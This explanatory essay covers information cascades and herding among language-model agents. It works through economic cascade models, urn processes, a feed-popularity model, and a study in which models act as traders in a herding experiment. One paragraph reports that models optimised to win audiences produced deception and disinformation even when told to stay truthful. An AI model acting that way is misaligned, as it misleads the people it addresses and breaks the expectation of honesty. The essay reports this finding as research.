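# Whether information cascades among AI agents track popularity or truth

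## What it means for a cascade to follow popularity or truth

In economics, an informational cascade is a run of decisions in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Economists developed the theory in the early 1990s to explain why crowds settle so quickly on one option, and why that option is so often a poor one. Researchers now apply it to populations of language-model agents. These are programs in which a language model receives a prompt, sees some information and takes an action, such as answering a question, casting a vote or writing a post. Agents that work side by side often see a popularity signal, meaning any visible record of what other agents have chosen, such as a count, a ranking or a list of peers who agree. Early choices can then shape later ones, and a claim that comes to dominate may have done so because it is correct or just because it got ahead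 early.

Suppose ten agents answer a question in turn. The answer is A or B, and both are equally likely at the outset. Each agent has its own evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and sees the running tally of votes. Eight choose A and two choose B. If they had answered in isolation, the odds on A would be about 161 to 1, because each vote for A multiplies the odds by 7/3, each vote for B divides them by 7/3, and A leads by six votes. When agents see the tally and reason correctly from it, the same result gives A odds of only about 3 to 1, since most of the eight chose A because others had.

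### Two meanings of "cascade"

People who study social media also use "cascade" for the chain of shares, replies or follow-up claims that starts from a single item. This is a spreading cascade, and its size is the number of agents or claims it reaches. Either kind can occur without the other. If a bug report passes through five hundred agents and each reruns the code before forwarding it, the spreading cascade is large but there is no informational cascade. Ten agents can also form an informational cascade by copying a tally, without passing anything on. The size of a spreading cascade is therefore poor evidence of whether agents ignored what they knew.

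Unanimity is also poor evidence of a cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of theory, distinguishes a cascade from a herd, which is any outcome in which everyone behaves alike from some point on. Herds form even when everyone can see everyone else's evidence, because the evidence accumulates until they all make the right choice. In a cascade, an agent would have made the same choice even if its own evidence had pointed the other way.

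### How two choices can silence the rest

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the classic derivation. Individuals decide in a fixed order whether to adopt some behaviour. Before any signals arrive, adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each individual receives one private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees, which is right with probability p > 1/2. Each also sees all the earlier decisions, but not the signals behind them. An individual whose information is evenly balanced decides by flipping a coin.

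The first person follows her signal. Suppose she adopts. The second person can infer that her signal was favourable. If his own signal is also favourable, he adopts; if it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and he flips the coin. Suppose he adopts too, and the third person has an unfavourable signal. She knows that the first person had a favourable signal. The second probably did as well, though he may have had an unfavourable one and adopted because of the coin flip.

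If adopting is right, two adoptions in a row have probability p × (p + (1−p)/2), which is p(1+p)/2. If adopting is wrong, they have probability (1−p)(2−p)/2. Her own contrary signal has probability 1−p in the first case and p in the second. Multiplying the probabilities within each case and taking the ratio gives odds of (1+p) to (2−p) in favour of adopting. Since p exceeds one half, these odds are better than even, so she adopts whatever her signal is. At p = 0.7, she puts the chance that adopting is right at 57% despite her contrary signal.

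The third individual's choice reveals nothing about her private signal, so learning stops there. The fourth individual faces the same problem and makes the same choice, as does everyone after. Thousands of private signals may favour rejection without affecting anyone's choice.

If the first two choices differ, they cancel, and the third individual is in the same position as the first, so the process repeats in pairs. A pair fails to start a cascade with probability p(1−p), which is 21% at p = 0.7. The chance that ten individuals choose without starting a cascade is then about 0.04%. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this chance stays below 0.1% even when the signals are almost uninformative.

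The error rate follows directly. Each pair starts a wrong cascade with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, or restarts the process with probability p(1−p). Summing over all the possible restarts means dividing the first quantity by 1−p(1−p), so the eventual probability of a wrong cascade is

(1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²)).

At p = 0.7 this is 0.39/1.58, or about 25%. The table compares it with the error rates of one agent acting alone and of a majority vote over ten independent signals, with ties broken by a coin flip.

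| Accuracy of one signal (p) | One agent alone is wrong | The herd ends up wrong | Ten pooled signals are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | 0.1% |

The herd does beat the individual, so copying is sensible for each person who does it. But at p = 0.7 it beats the individual by five percentage points, where pooling ten signals gains twenty, and pooling a hundred would cut the error below one in ten thousand. The herd's error stays at 25% however large the crowd grows. (The last column assumes that signals err independently. Ten copies of one language model reading the same documents may well share their mistakes, and then a poll of isolated copies is worth less than the column suggests.)

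This also accounts for the 3-to-1 odds in the opening example. An eight-to-two tally can arise in this model only if the first two pairs of agents split, the fifth and sixth agreed, and the last four copied them. The split pairs cancel out and the copies add no evidence, so the odds depend only on the two agreeing choices, which have a probability of 0.595 if A is right and 0.195 if it is wrong. Any further votes for A would also be copies and would not change the odds.

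This can happen even if agents don't see who chose what, or in which order. In the 1992 model, the difference between the number of adoptions and the number of rejections gives an agent the same information as the whole history, so a simple vote counter is enough.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar result independently. In his opening example, a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Background knowledge slightly favours restaurant A, at 51 to 49, and each person also has a private signal of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she follows the background odds and also goes to A. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the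 same position she was. All hundred eat at A. One choice is enough to start this cascade because the background odds break the tie, which is broken by a coin flip in the other model.

Banerjee calls the problem a herd externality. The second diner makes the best choice she can for herself, but that choice hides her evidence from the 98 people behind her. If she had followed her own signal, the third diner would have gone to B, and so would everyone else. Banerjee also shows that a large population can do better if the first few choosers cannot see one another's choices, because this preserves more information for those who choose later.

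The result depends on how coarse the choices are. If each person announces a best guess on a continuous scale and is penalized for its distance from the true value, the guess reveals the evidence behind it, and in Banerjee's example the guesses converge on the truth. A yes-or-no vote is about the least informative thing an agent can show later agents. Agents that post their confidence, or the documents they relied on, are better placed than the model's diners, at least if the others read what they post.

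The order in which individuals act and small differences in their accuracy also matter. If the first individual is slightly more accurate than the rest, the second defers at once and the whole population follows one signal. If the first is slightly less accurate, the second still uses his own signal, which leaves everyone from the third onward better off.

Cascades of this sort are also fragile, unlike most kinds of conformity, because the evidence behind them doesn't grow with the crowd as social pressure does. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public signal, even one slightly weaker than a single private signal, can break a cascade that millions have joined. With repeated releases of public evidence, the correct cascade eventually forms. In their numerical example, with p = 0.75 and a thousand individuals, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is 81% without public signals,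 86% with an average of one, and 98% with an average of ten.

### Early luck in an urn

The agents in these models reason carefully, but popularity can also reinforce itself without any reasoning if agents mostly encounter what is already popular and pick from what they encounter. A process in which popular things gain popularity faster is called rich-get-richer dynamics, cumulative advantage or preferential attachment. Its simplest model is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue. At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back together with another of the same colour. The colours represent two competing claims, and the balls represent endorsements.

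The shares of the two colours do not tend to even out, even though neither colour has any merit over the other. After n draws, any particular sequence with k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, whatever the order of the colours. There are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly k reds is 1/(n+1), the same for every k. After 99 draws, for example, having drawn no reds is as likely as having drawn fifty. The share of reds settles in the long run, but at a uniformly random level. That level depends mostly on the first few draws, when one extra ball changes the odds a great deal.

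Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, a review of generalised urn models, notes that this starting position gives the sequence of colours exactly the same probabilities as independent tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn once, at random, before the first toss. The history of a single platform, however long, therefore cannot distinguish a population that copies itself from a population of independent agents with a fixed preference. A claim that holds steady at 80% support is equally compatible with both. Only a rerun from the start, with the same two claims, can separate them, because a fixed preference would produce the same level of support again, while a lead that came from early luck usually would not recur.

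An urn model can include merit by making the chance of a draw depend on quality as well as count. In *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) give each colour a fixed fitness f and let it win the next ball with probability proportional to f × (count)^β, where β sets the strength of the feedback. When β is 1 or less, the fitter colour is certain to take the lead eventually and keep it. When β exceeds 1, reinforcement grows faster than the count, and the less fit colour has a real chance of gaining a monopoly, meaning that it wins every new ball from some point on.

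With β at 1, the better option can take a very long time to win. *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2014) measures how long the race stays open, meaning the time until the last tie. Suppose the better option is 10% fitter and each side starts with one ball. The chance that a tie is still to come falls with time t no faster than t to the power −0.1, so for that chance to drop tenfold, the number of steps has to grow at least ten-billion-fold. Without the rich-get-richer effect, a few thousand extra steps would be enough. A slight difference in merit makes very long races more likely than no difference at all, which the paper calls the "struggle of the fittest". A population of agents that stops after ten thousand votes may therefore never see the correction that the theorem guarantees.

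### When a lead corrects itself

Whether a lead survives depends on how likely the next agent is to pick the leading option, compared with that option's current share. Let A be the worse of two options and x its share of all choices so far. The response curve f(x) is the probability that the next agent picks A, given that share. After n choices, the next one changes A's share by (f(x) − x)/(n+1) on average. The share therefore tends to fall if f(x) is below x, where the curve lies below the diagonal on a graph of f against x, and to rise if f(x) is above x.

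The process is self-correcting if A, the worse option, cannot hold a majority in the long run, whatever its starting share. If A can, the process is prone to lock-in, where an early leader stays ahead whatever its merit. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) prove in *The marginal majority effect* that, under mild conditions on the curve, lock-in is possible exactly when f(x) is greater than x for some x above 0.5. This means that at some level of majority support for A, an even larger majority of the next agents would choose it.

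For Pólya's urn, the curve is the diagonal itself, so nothing pulls the share in either direction and it stays wherever chance put it. With merit and proportional feedback, the curve lies below the diagonal everywhere between 0 and 1. With β = 2, the curve crosses the diagonal. The crossing is at 60% if the better option is one and a half times as fit, and a worse option whose share passes 60% tends to keep gaining.

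van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, works through an example with people. Suppose 15% would choose A if left to themselves, but by accident 95% of the early choosers took it. If later choosers land halfway between their own leaning and the crowd, they pick A 55% of the time. Once as many of them have chosen as came before, A's share is down to 75%, which pulls less strongly on the next group, and so on. The slide ends where the curve meets the diagonal, and under this halfway rule that is at 15%. Every individual in the example is heavily influenced, and the crowd still recovers. Strong influence on each person is not sufficient for lock-in.

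His reanalysis of six earlier studies found this pattern throughout. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, a group of actors unanimously named the wrong line as a match, and 37% of subjects' answers agreed with them. Most answers did not follow the group, although the result is famous as evidence of conformity, and a single dissenter reduced the figure to 9%. In a laboratory version of the 1992 cascade model, subjects who saw about 90% of their predecessors choose wrongly did so themselves 77% of the time. When 64% of their predecessors had chosen wrongly, they did so 57% of the time. Subjects trusted their own signals more than they should have under the theory, and the errors became less common as more people chose. If people trust their own signals enough, the cascade predicted for perfectly rational people breaks down.

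Lock-in does happen, though, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues found that its most common cause is a jump in influence at the halfway mark, which often occurs because some people attend only to which option is ahead. Earlier models assumed that influence grows smoothly with the size of the majority. Let d be the gap in appeal, the difference between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular, and M the size of the jump. Lock-in is possible if M is larger than d. Suppose A and B would draw 45% and 55% at equal popularity, so d is 0.10, and M is 0.16. Just past the halfway mark, A's chance rises by half the jump, from 45% to 53%, so a bare majority can sustain itself. In their reanalysis of three experiments, on politics, matters of fact and matters of taste, this condition predicted most of the cases in which groups locked in. If an interface shows agents only which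 option leads, and no counts, popularity can influence them only through the jump.

All of this evidence concerns people, but the condition applies to any choosers whose next choice depends on the current shares. An experimenter can measure f(x) for a language-model agent by varying the count in the prompt.

### What truth-tracking requires

A population can be right without following the truth. An outcome tracks the truth if it would have been different had the truth been different, with early popularity held fixed. The 1992 model shows why early popularity must be held fixed. At p = 0.7 the popular option is correct 75% of the time, so popularity and correctness would be clearly correlated across a thousand finished tallies. But if the first two choices are held at "adopt" and the truth is switched from adopting to rejecting, the later signals mostly switch too, while every choice from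 the third agent on stays the same. The whole correlation comes from the first one or two agents who used their own evidence. The urn with merit and proportional feedback does track the truth. Whichever colour has the early lead, swapping the merits changes the eventual winner, though the change may take longer than a human lifetime.

Correlation can mislead for other reasons. The agents who post first may also be the best informed, so true claims collect early votes and a later agent that only counts votes appears to track truth. True claims may also be more familiar from a model's training text, in which case an equally familiar false claim would have spread just as well. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter has to test every combination of truth and early support and see which of the two affects the result.

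This definition doesn't apply to matters of taste, such as which of two songs is better, because there is no truth to switch. Popularity can instead be compared with an independent baseline, which is what the same agents choose when they can't see one another's choices. Popularity has gone wrong if it departs from that baseline, or if separate populations with the same options end up with different favourites. The Music Lab experiment made the second comparison with song downloads.

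van de Rijt uses the independent baseline for taste and fact alike. The better option, by his definition, is the one that at least half of people pick when they choose alone, and he says openly that it need not be the more truthful one. That suits his question, which is whether a crowd can end up somewhere its members would not have gone separately. For a factual claim it is the wrong standard, and self-correction there has to mean movement toward the truth. If six agents in ten, each working alone, make the same arithmetical mistake, then a population that starts with a lucky majority for the right answer and drifts back to the mistake has corrected itself by his definition.

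## A model of truth-seeking agents who are shown popular claims

The diners and adopters in the 1992 models see what everyone before them chose. *Learning from Viral Information* (Dasaratha and He, 2022) instead models readers of a social media feed, who see only a few posts, picked by an algorithm that favours posts other readers liked. These readers reason correctly, know how the algorithm works and want only to endorse what is true, but popularity can still lead the whole population to the wrong answer and keep it there.

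### The feed and the virality weight

A question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and agents arrive one at a time. Each has a private signal that points to the right answer with probability q, which is above one half. On a social media platform, the signal would be a news story that the agent has found. She posts it to a common pool, where it starts with a popularity score of 1. She also sees K earlier signals from the pool and endorses C of them, which adds a point to the score of each. She gains from every endorsed signal that is correct. She can read the sampled signals but not their scores or ages, and she doesn't know how many agents came before her, so popularity affects her only by influencing which signals she sees.

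The virality weight λ sets the strength of that selection. With probability λ, the algorithm draws a signal in proportion to its score, and otherwise it draws one uniformly at random. Endorsements therefore have no effect on the feed at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 a signal with twice the score of another is twice as likely to appear.

Viral accuracy, written x, is the share of all popularity points that belong to correct signals. It determines how good the feed is. Once the pool is large, a sampled signal is correct with probability

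s = λx + (1−λ)q,

since a draw by popularity is correct with probability x and a uniform draw with probability q.

Each agent adds C + 1 points, one for her own signal and C for her endorsements. The expected share of these points that are correct, plotted against x, serves as the response curve. Popularity can settle only where this curve meets the diagonal.

### Where popularity settles

Dasaratha and He prove that viral accuracy converges with probability 1 to one of a finite number of steady states. There is always an informative one, in which most sampled signals are correct. A misleading one, in which most sampled signals are wrong, exists once λ reaches a critical value λ*, and never below it. (For some values of q, K and C even λ = 1 is not enough, but if K and C are large there is always a threshold.)

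Popularity is useful when λ is below λ*. An agent's best strategy is then to endorse with the majority of her sample, and the informative state becomes more accurate as λ rises. A signal that reached the feed through its score reflects the judgement of the agents who endorsed it, each of whom had compared several signals, so a few popular posts can be better evidence than the same number of random ones.

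At λ* expected accuracy drops abruptly because the risk of a misleading outcome jumps from zero to a positive value. The curve touches the diagonal at a point that attracts x from below and repels it from above. With positive probability, x approaches this point from below and never passes it, because each new agent moves the total less than the one before, and random fluctuations die away faster than the drift.

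Dasaratha and He could not solve for the chance of ending in each state, so they simulated it with q = 0.55 and C = 3. The last two columns of the table are for the lowest λ they simulated above the threshold.

| Signals in the feed (K) | Critical value λ* | Expected accuracy just below λ* | Expected accuracy above λ* | Chance of the misleading state above λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.878 | 0.857 | 0.673 | 32% |
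| 8 | 0.783 | 0.862 | 0.673 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.718 | 0.866 | 0.703 | 27% |

Longer feeds lower the threshold. When the ranking is mild, agents who read ten posts are slightly more accurate than agents who read six, but they can get stuck under rankings where agents who read six would not.

### A worked example

As an illustration of the model's rules, take K = 5, C = 2 and q = 0.55, and suppose that every agent endorses two signals from the majority side of her sample. Let M(s) be the chance that at least three of her five signals are correct:

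M(s) = 10s³(1−s)² + 5s⁴(1−s) + s⁵.

Each agent adds three points. One goes to a correct signal with probability q, and the other two both go to correct signals with probability M(s). Steady states therefore solve

x = (q + 2M(s))/3.

At λ = 0, s is 0.55, M is 0.593 and x is 0.58. At λ = 0.5 there is again one solution, at 0.62. At λ = 1 there are three, at 0.82, 0.43 and 0.26. The middle one is unstable: from just above it viral accuracy tends to climb to 0.82, and from just below it tends to sink to 0.26. The misleading state first appears at a λ of about 0.95, when the informative state is at 0.81. (Above that threshold majority endorsement need not be the best strategy, so the figures for λ = 1 describe agents who simply follow the majority.)

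The low state sustains itself. When correct signals have 26% of the popularity, a sample of five has a correct majority only 11% of the time, so 89% of agents endorse two wrong signals. New signals are still right 55% of the time. Of the three points each agent adds, an average of 0.55 go to correct signals through her own signal and 0.22 through her endorsements. That totals 0.77 of three points, which keeps the correct share at 26%.

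In the urn with merit, the better option always won in the end when feedback was proportional to popularity. Sampling at λ = 1 is also proportional, but the worse side can keep its lead because agents look at several signals and act on the majority. Taking a majority exaggerates the lead of whichever side is ahead. For example, if 30% of the popularity is correct, then 30% of sampled signals are correct, but only 16% of samples have a correct majority.

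The example also shows when the outcome tracks the truth. Suppose that λ = 1 and answer A holds 70% of the popularity after enough agents that chance matters little. If A is true, its share rises to 82%. If B is true, viral accuracy starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.26, so A still wins with 74%. If A's early share is only 55%, the true answer wins even if it is B, because B's 45% is above the unstable point. So the true answer wins as long as neither answer's early share exceeds about 57%. Above that, the early leader wins whether or not it is true.

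### Why careful agents stay wrong

An agent can't tell whether her society has settled in the misleading state, because she sees only one sample. A clear majority for A in that sample could come from an informative society where A is true or a misleading one where B is true. If she knew her society was misleading, she would endorse the minority side.

In the simulation with K = 6 and λ = 0.88, societies reach the informative state 68% of the time, and 82% of sampled signals are then correct. In the other 32%, only 31% are. Suppose she sees four signals for A and two for B. If A is true, the probability of that sample, leaving out a factor common to both cases, is

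0.68 × 0.82⁴ × 0.18² + 0.32 × 0.31⁴ × 0.69² ≈ 0.011,

and if B is true it is

0.68 × 0.82² × 0.18⁴ + 0.32 × 0.31² × 0.69⁴ ≈ 0.007.

The four-to-two sample makes her 61% sure of A, or odds of about 1.5 to 1. Just below the threshold, the same sample would have made her 95% sure. Her own signal is worth only 0.55 to 0.45, or 1.2 to 1, so even after fully accounting for the danger, she is right to follow the feed and endorse A when her signal favours B.

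Agents in the same society tend to be right or wrong together. Following a four-to-two majority is right 61% of the time across many societies, but in a misleading society it leads most agents to the wrong side. After reading their feeds, agents in a misleading society give the truth a 37% chance on average. Each wrong endorsement then helps determine what the next agent sees, which Dasaratha and He describe as a social form of confirmation bias.

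Well above the threshold, agents become more cautious. With K = 10, those who see a narrow majority start to follow their own signals some of the time, and more often as λ rises. Expected accuracy recovers from 0.67 at λ = 0.76 to 0.73 at λ = 0.92, then falls again. If they had all kept following the majority, raising λ would only have reduced accuracy.

This is not a cascade in the 1992 sense, where later private signals stop mattering. Every agent's signal enters the pool, where others may see and endorse it, and an agent who sees an evenly split sample always sides with her own signal. Correct claims keep arriving and some agents keep endorsing them, so a population can be stuck even while its members disagree and take in new evidence.

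The misleading state may also be harder to dislodge than a cascade in the 1992 model, which a single public signal could break. In the worked example, moving from this state past the unstable point takes about 0.9 extra correct points for every agent who has already acted, or roughly 9,000 after 10,000 agents. A trusted announcement might work faster by changing what agents believe, but the model doesn't include one.

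### Popularity has the same shape either way

Some posts collect far more endorsements than others in this model, even though every correct signal is as good as every other. Dasaratha and He show that the distribution of scores has a power-law tail: the proportion of signals with score r falls off as r to the power −γ. For correct signals, at λ = 1,

γ = 2 + q/((1+C)x − q),

where the denominator is the average number of correct signals that each agent endorses. The formula for wrong signals has 1−q on top and the average number of wrong endorsements below. The smaller γ is, the more extreme the hits.

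In the worked example, γ is 2.29 for correct signals in the informative state and about 7.3 for wrong ones. In the misleading state, it is 2.25 for wrong signals and 4.4 for correct ones. The most popular signals belong to whichever side is winning, and their distribution looks almost the same whether that side is right or wrong. The feedback produces heavily skewed votes in both states, so finding them on a live platform doesn't show which state it is in.

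### Random posts early, popular posts later

A higher λ improves the good outcome but also makes the bad outcome possible. Dasaratha and He get around this trade-off by having the platform show random posts at first (λ = 0) and switch to popular ones (λ = 1) after a set number of agents. If the random period is long enough, viral accuracy ends up arbitrarily close to its level in the informative state at λ = 1, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. No fixed λ has a more accurate steady state.

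In the worked example, the random feed brings viral accuracy to about 0.58. This is well above the unstable point at 0.43, so after the switch popularity raises accuracy to 0.82. The early period has to be long enough for the effect of an unlucky start to fade. Banerjee's proposal to hide the first few choices rests on the same idea.

The platform can apply the rule without judging which posts are true, but it has to recognise when a question is new. The rule also gives early agents a worse feed. Dasaratha and He suggest that regulators could limit viral content early in the discussion of an issue and relax the limit later.

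### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The model is about people on social media, and it makes generous assumptions about them, such as that they know λ and can work out how selection has shaped what they see. These assumptions matter less below λ*, where following the majority is the best policy anyway, than above it, where only an agent who understands the danger becomes more cautious.

Language models can do this kind of reasoning when they are given the numbers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, along with the reports' reliability and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both came within 0.001 of the exact Bayesian answer on all 998 problems in one set. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, they did so on 319 and 435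 problems respectively. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the reference answer used figures the models no longer had, but an agent reading a ranked feed usually lacks those figures too. Weaker models had trouble even with the figures. When three reports repeated one source and so were bound to agree, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports.

Selection also hurts agents that have to act on what they see. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark that tests causal thinking through games, language-model agents had a survival rate of 63.8% when selection bias distorted their data and 72.5% when the sampling was balanced.

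Assuming independent signals is a much bigger problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. Using better models doesn't seem to solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

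This is a serious problem for the proposed remedy, because waiting to show popular posts helps when early agents make different mistakes but entrenches a mistake they share. If shared errors make most agents' signals wrong on a question, so that q is 0.45 rather than 0.55, the worked example is reversed. Viral accuracy is 0.42 after the random early period and falls to 0.18 after the switch. A longer early period makes that result more certain. If the platform had shown popular posts from the start, the truth would have had some chance of gaining an early lead by luck, and viral accuracy would then have settled at 0.74.

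*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that most models heavily discount exact repetitions, so they don't simply count copies. But two agents with the same misconception will usually word it differently, and neither has copied the other. The paper also found that models adopt another source's error more readily when it matches a wrong answer they already found plausible, and shared training would tend to produce such matches.

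The model assumes that agents want to be accurate, but its results hold for any preferences that make following the majority strictly best whenever no misleading state exists. Dasaratha and He note that just wanting to endorse popular signals would be enough. The results might not hold for agents who cared about the long-run accuracy of the whole society, perhaps because they would endorse their own evidence when it contradicted the feed.

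The model leaves out agents who alter the evidence they post. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) optimised language models to win over customers, voters and social media audiences, and found that they produced more deception and disinformation even when explicitly told to stay truthful. In one example, a post gave a death toll of 80 when the reported figure was at least 78. If agents alter their own signals in this way, q falls, and as q approaches one half, the wrong side becomes nearly as likely to win as the right one.

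### Copying what appears to work

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) tests copying whatever performs best, a possible alternative to following popularity, in 2,301 simulations of scientific communities. Each of 20 to 200 simulated scientists runs experiments on an artificial world that mixes regular patterns with noise, then fits a small neural network to the results as a theory. Scientists whose theories fit badly tend to copy parts of other scientists' theories. They see no vote counts, and a setting called success bias determines how strongly they prefer theories that appear most successful.

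A theory's apparent success is how well it predicts the data its scientist has collected. Scientists in the simulation can't check its actual success, which is how well it predicts new points from the world. The two differ when a theory overfits, capturing accidents of the data rather than the pattern behind them. This gap appeared even without copying, and it grew steeply as the world became more complex. Larger networks, which can memorise more noise, widened it further. With the largest networks, the most copied scientists were no better than scientists chosen at random.

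Success bias slightly raised the average theory's apparent success but left its actual success almost unchanged, slightly lower if anything. The effects were larger at the extremes, where the worst quarter of theories got better (the correlation between success bias and actual success was 0.36) and the best quarter got worse (−0.57). Communities with a strong bias dropped unsuccessful theories quickly, but their members' predictions also became much more alike, which left fewer different ideas to develop into a better theory. A strong bias therefore suits tasks where the aim is to avoid disasters, but hurts where one excellent answer is worth more than many decent ones.

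Louis and Dubova then let an optimiser choose the communities' settings to maximise apparent success. In all six worlds it picked strong success bias and the largest networks. Compared with communities given random settings, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success. The model's scientists each hold one theory and all follow the same copying rule, so these percentiles won't carry over to real laboratories or to language-model agents, but the mechanism requires few assumptions. In Dasaratha and He's model a false claim wins because it got ahead early, while here a theory can win by fitting real data and still be wrong, because it is judged on the same data it was fitted to.

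## Agents with private evidence in a simulated market

In the models so far, the outcome depends on how much weight agents give their own evidence when the crowd disagrees with it. Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, measured that weight in actual language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026, first published in September 2025). They reran a laboratory experiment on herding that Cipriani and Guarino had published in 2009, using language models as the traders in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London.

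### Eight traders and one asset

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders take turns in random order to buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. Each has a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is correct 70% of the time. Traders see the earlier trades and the current price, but not each other's signals. A computer program acts as the market maker, taking the other side of each trade and then resetting the price.

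Before each trade, every trader states what she would do with a white signal and with a blue one. The computer then picks one trader, draws her signal and carries out the matching choice. This directly tests for an informational cascade, because a trader who gives the same answer for both signals is ignoring her evidence.

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all from 2024 or early 2025. In each version of the experiment, each model went through four sessions of eight trades and made up to 256 decisions. These decisions are far from independent, because the eight agents in a session run on the same model and see the same prices and trades. Each model therefore faced only 32 distinct situations.

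### Why a price changes the problem

The three versions differ in how the price responds to trades. In the first, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. Suppose the first two traders buy. The market maker infers two white signals and raises the price from 50 to 70 and then to 84.48. If the third trader has a blue signal, it cancels one of the white ones and leaves a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. She should sell, because she can get 84.48 for an asset she values at 70, whereas in the 1992 cascade model she would copy the first two traders.

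The same holds after any history. If earlier trades imply a probability q that the asset is worth 100, the price is 100q. A white signal raises the trader's own valuation to

100 × 0.7q / (0.7q + 0.3(1−q)),

which is always above the price, and a blue signal always lowers it below the price. She should therefore follow her signal, and her trade then reveals it to everyone else. Avery and Zemsky made this argument in 1998. The price already includes what the crowd knows, so a trader can profit only from what she knows herself. Votes and endorsements usually lack this feature, because backing a popular claim costs no more than backing an unpopular one.

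The argument fails if the price lags behind the evidence. In the second version, the market maker assigns only a 15% chance to anything having happened to change the asset's value, and treats most trades as noise. Two purchases raise the price to just 58. A trader who receives a signal knows that something has happened, so even with a blue signal she values the asset at about 69 and should buy. In the third version, the price stays at 50, which restores the conditions of the 1992 model. Copying is then the best choice once either side leads by two trades.

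### What the traders did

The model figures below are averages over the four language models. The human figures are from the 2009 experiment, which did not include a fixed price.

| Price | Traders | Follow both signals | Follow one, no trade on the other | Same trade on either signal | No trade on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts fully | Humans | 46% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| Adjusts fully | Models | 61% | 29% | 9% | 0.1% |
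| Adjusts slowly | Humans | 51% | 20% | 12% | 17% |
| Adjusts slowly | Models | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | Models | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

Cascade trading, in which a trader makes the same trade whichever signal it receives, made up 0 to 9% of the models' decisions, compared with 12 to 19% of the professionals'. The models' cascades were all contrarian, meaning that, regardless of its signal, the agent sold after others had mostly bought or bought after others had mostly sold.

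### Ignoring the crowd

The agents' stated reasons suggest why. At a price of 15.52, one agent bought on a blue signal, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 made the asset worth 30. It ignored the earlier selling that had lowered the price. Given both that selling and the blue signal, the asset was worth about 7. When Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify the reasons, agents valued the asset from the signal alone in about 63% of them and considered the trading history or the market trend in only 10 to 24%, depending on the version.

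Hansen and Lee caution that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, but many of the trades are consistent with those reasons. An agent that always values the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one follows its signal while the price is between those values. When the price equals one of them, the agent has no reason to trade on the matching signal, and when the price is above 70 or below 30, it trades against the crowd. A single purchase takes the price to 70 with full adjustment, but with slow adjustment purchases must outnumber sales by six to push it past 70, so the same agent looks almost perfectly rational. The 97% in the table is therefore weak evidence that the models had considered the crowd's choices and found them unconvincing.

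The models never herded, although herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of decisions with the slow price and 38% with the fixed one. People also follow their own information more than is optimal, according to a 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker reported in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026).

The fixed-price version comes closest to a visible vote count, but its 0% may not show that agents are immune to popularity. The printed instructions describe a market maker that sets the price from past trades, and they include no separate wording for the fixed price. An agent that believed them could take a price of 50 as a sign that earlier trades had been uninformative. The instructions also give the signal's accuracy as a number, which makes the private evidence unusually easy to use. By contrast, agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*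 (2026) herded strongly when recommending songs, a task with no correct answer.

Even in the market, small changes to the prompt changed the result. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision. Claude 3.7 made this mistake much less often. With the fixed price, Llama 3 made the same trade every time, whichever signal it received, and most of those decisions count as herding under the study's scheme. But an eighth of all Llama 3's decisions in that condition came when neither side was ahead, and another eighth came when the lead was a single trade. We would expect this pattern if every agent made the same trade from the first turn, before there was a crowd to follow. A shared misreading can look just like herding, and the way to tell them apart is to check the first agent's choice, which it makes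 before seeing any others.

In another variant, the prompt told agents whenever following the herd was optimal. With the fixed price, they then herded in 87% of the cases when herding was optimal. With the slow price, their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, although Nova Pro still never herded.

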